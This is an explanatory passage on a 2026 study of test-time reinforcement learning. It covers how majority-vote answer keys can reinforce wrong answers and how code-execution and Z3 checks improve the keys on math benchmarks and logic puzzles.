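In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tested this method with five small models on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. They sampled 64 solutions to choose each key and trained on 32 of them. The method raised every model's score on every benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average rose from 23.0% to 45.9%.

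Much of this improvement probably didn't come from learning new mathematics. The same model's MATH-500 score rose from 32.7% to 65.5% after training on only the 30 AIME questions, without their answers, and so few questions are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. The model may instead have learned to use abilities it already had, for example by finishing its solutions within the token limit and stating the final answer clearly.

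#### How a false majority reinforces itself

The method goes wrong when the most common answer is incorrect. Suppose a model answers the pencil problem with 66 in 50% of its solutions, with 30 in 30% of them, and with various other answers in the rest. The method then uses 66 as the answer key, and the mean reward is 0.5. Solutions that reach 66 get an advantage of +0.5, and all others, including the correct ones, get −0.5.

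After the update, 66 is more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. If this continues until every solution gives 66, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The rewards for this problem then can't move the model back towards 30. Training on other problems might still correct the mistake, but each round makes this harder because the correct answer appears less often.

With an ordinary generated dataset, the teacher's answers stay the same while the student trains. A wrong answer can still teach the student a mistake, but that mistake doesn't change the answers in the dataset. The student's mistakes can affect later training answers if developers use it as the next teacher, as in R-Zero, where the accuracy of the majority answers fell over successive rounds.

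#### What tool checks changed

To interrupt the loop, Liao and colleagues added evidence from outside the vote. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program. A computer runs the program, and the second model compares the result with the solution's final answer. If they match, the solution counts for more in the vote. The key is

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

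where $w_i$ is $\omega$ for a solution that passes the check and 1 for any other. The reward stays the same, with a one for each solution that matches the key.

Suppose that 30 of 64 solutions to the pencil problem give the answer 66, and 20 give the correct answer, 30. An ordinary vote chooses 66. If 4 of the solutions giving 66 and 12 of those giving 30 pass the check, and $\omega$ is 5, then 66 gets 26 + 20 = 46 votes and 30 gets 8 + 60 = 68. The correct answer wins, even though the check made some mistakes.

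The checks improved on the ordinary vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points across models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved most on AIME, from 15.8% to 20.8%, and gained only 2.0 points on AMC and 1.6 on MATH-500. The majority answer was wrong much more often on hard problems, so the checks had more errors to correct.

Only the keys changed, not the questions, so this is more direct evidence that better keys help in reinforcement learning than the filtering experiments provide. The gains were modest partly because the checks changed the result of the vote for only 5.4% of AIME problems, 10.8% of AMC problems and 12.9% of MATH-500 problems.

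Running the code accounted for about half of the gain on AIME. When the second model judged the solutions without running any code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 18.3%. The choice of second model also mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored only 16.7% when it checked its own solutions with code. Two other models did almost as well with their own checks as with those of a separate coding model.

The coding model judged only about three quarters of the solutions correctly, and fewer than 40% of those it approved were right. Liao and colleagues found that giving approved solutions extra votes worked better than discarding all the others, because discarding them also removes correct solutions that the model wrongly rejected. With a very weak coding model, the keys became less stable than with an ordinary vote.

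The stage at which the model used the tool also mattered. Performance fell when Liao and colleagues let the model run code while solving the problems and then took an ordinary majority vote. They suggest that mistakes in using the tool mixed with mistakes in reasoning, and that the vote rewarded both.

The checks made the largest difference on a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle has two characters, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 52.1% of them before training. Rewarding it for matching its own majority answer lowered this to 48.6%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong answers can easily match.

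For the version with checks, a model translated each puzzle and proposed answer into logical constraints, and the program Z3 tested whether they were consistent. The model trained on this version solved 78.5% of the puzzles. This check is stronger than recomputing the arithmetic in a solution, because it tests the answer against the conditions of the puzzle. It can still fail if the translation is wrong.
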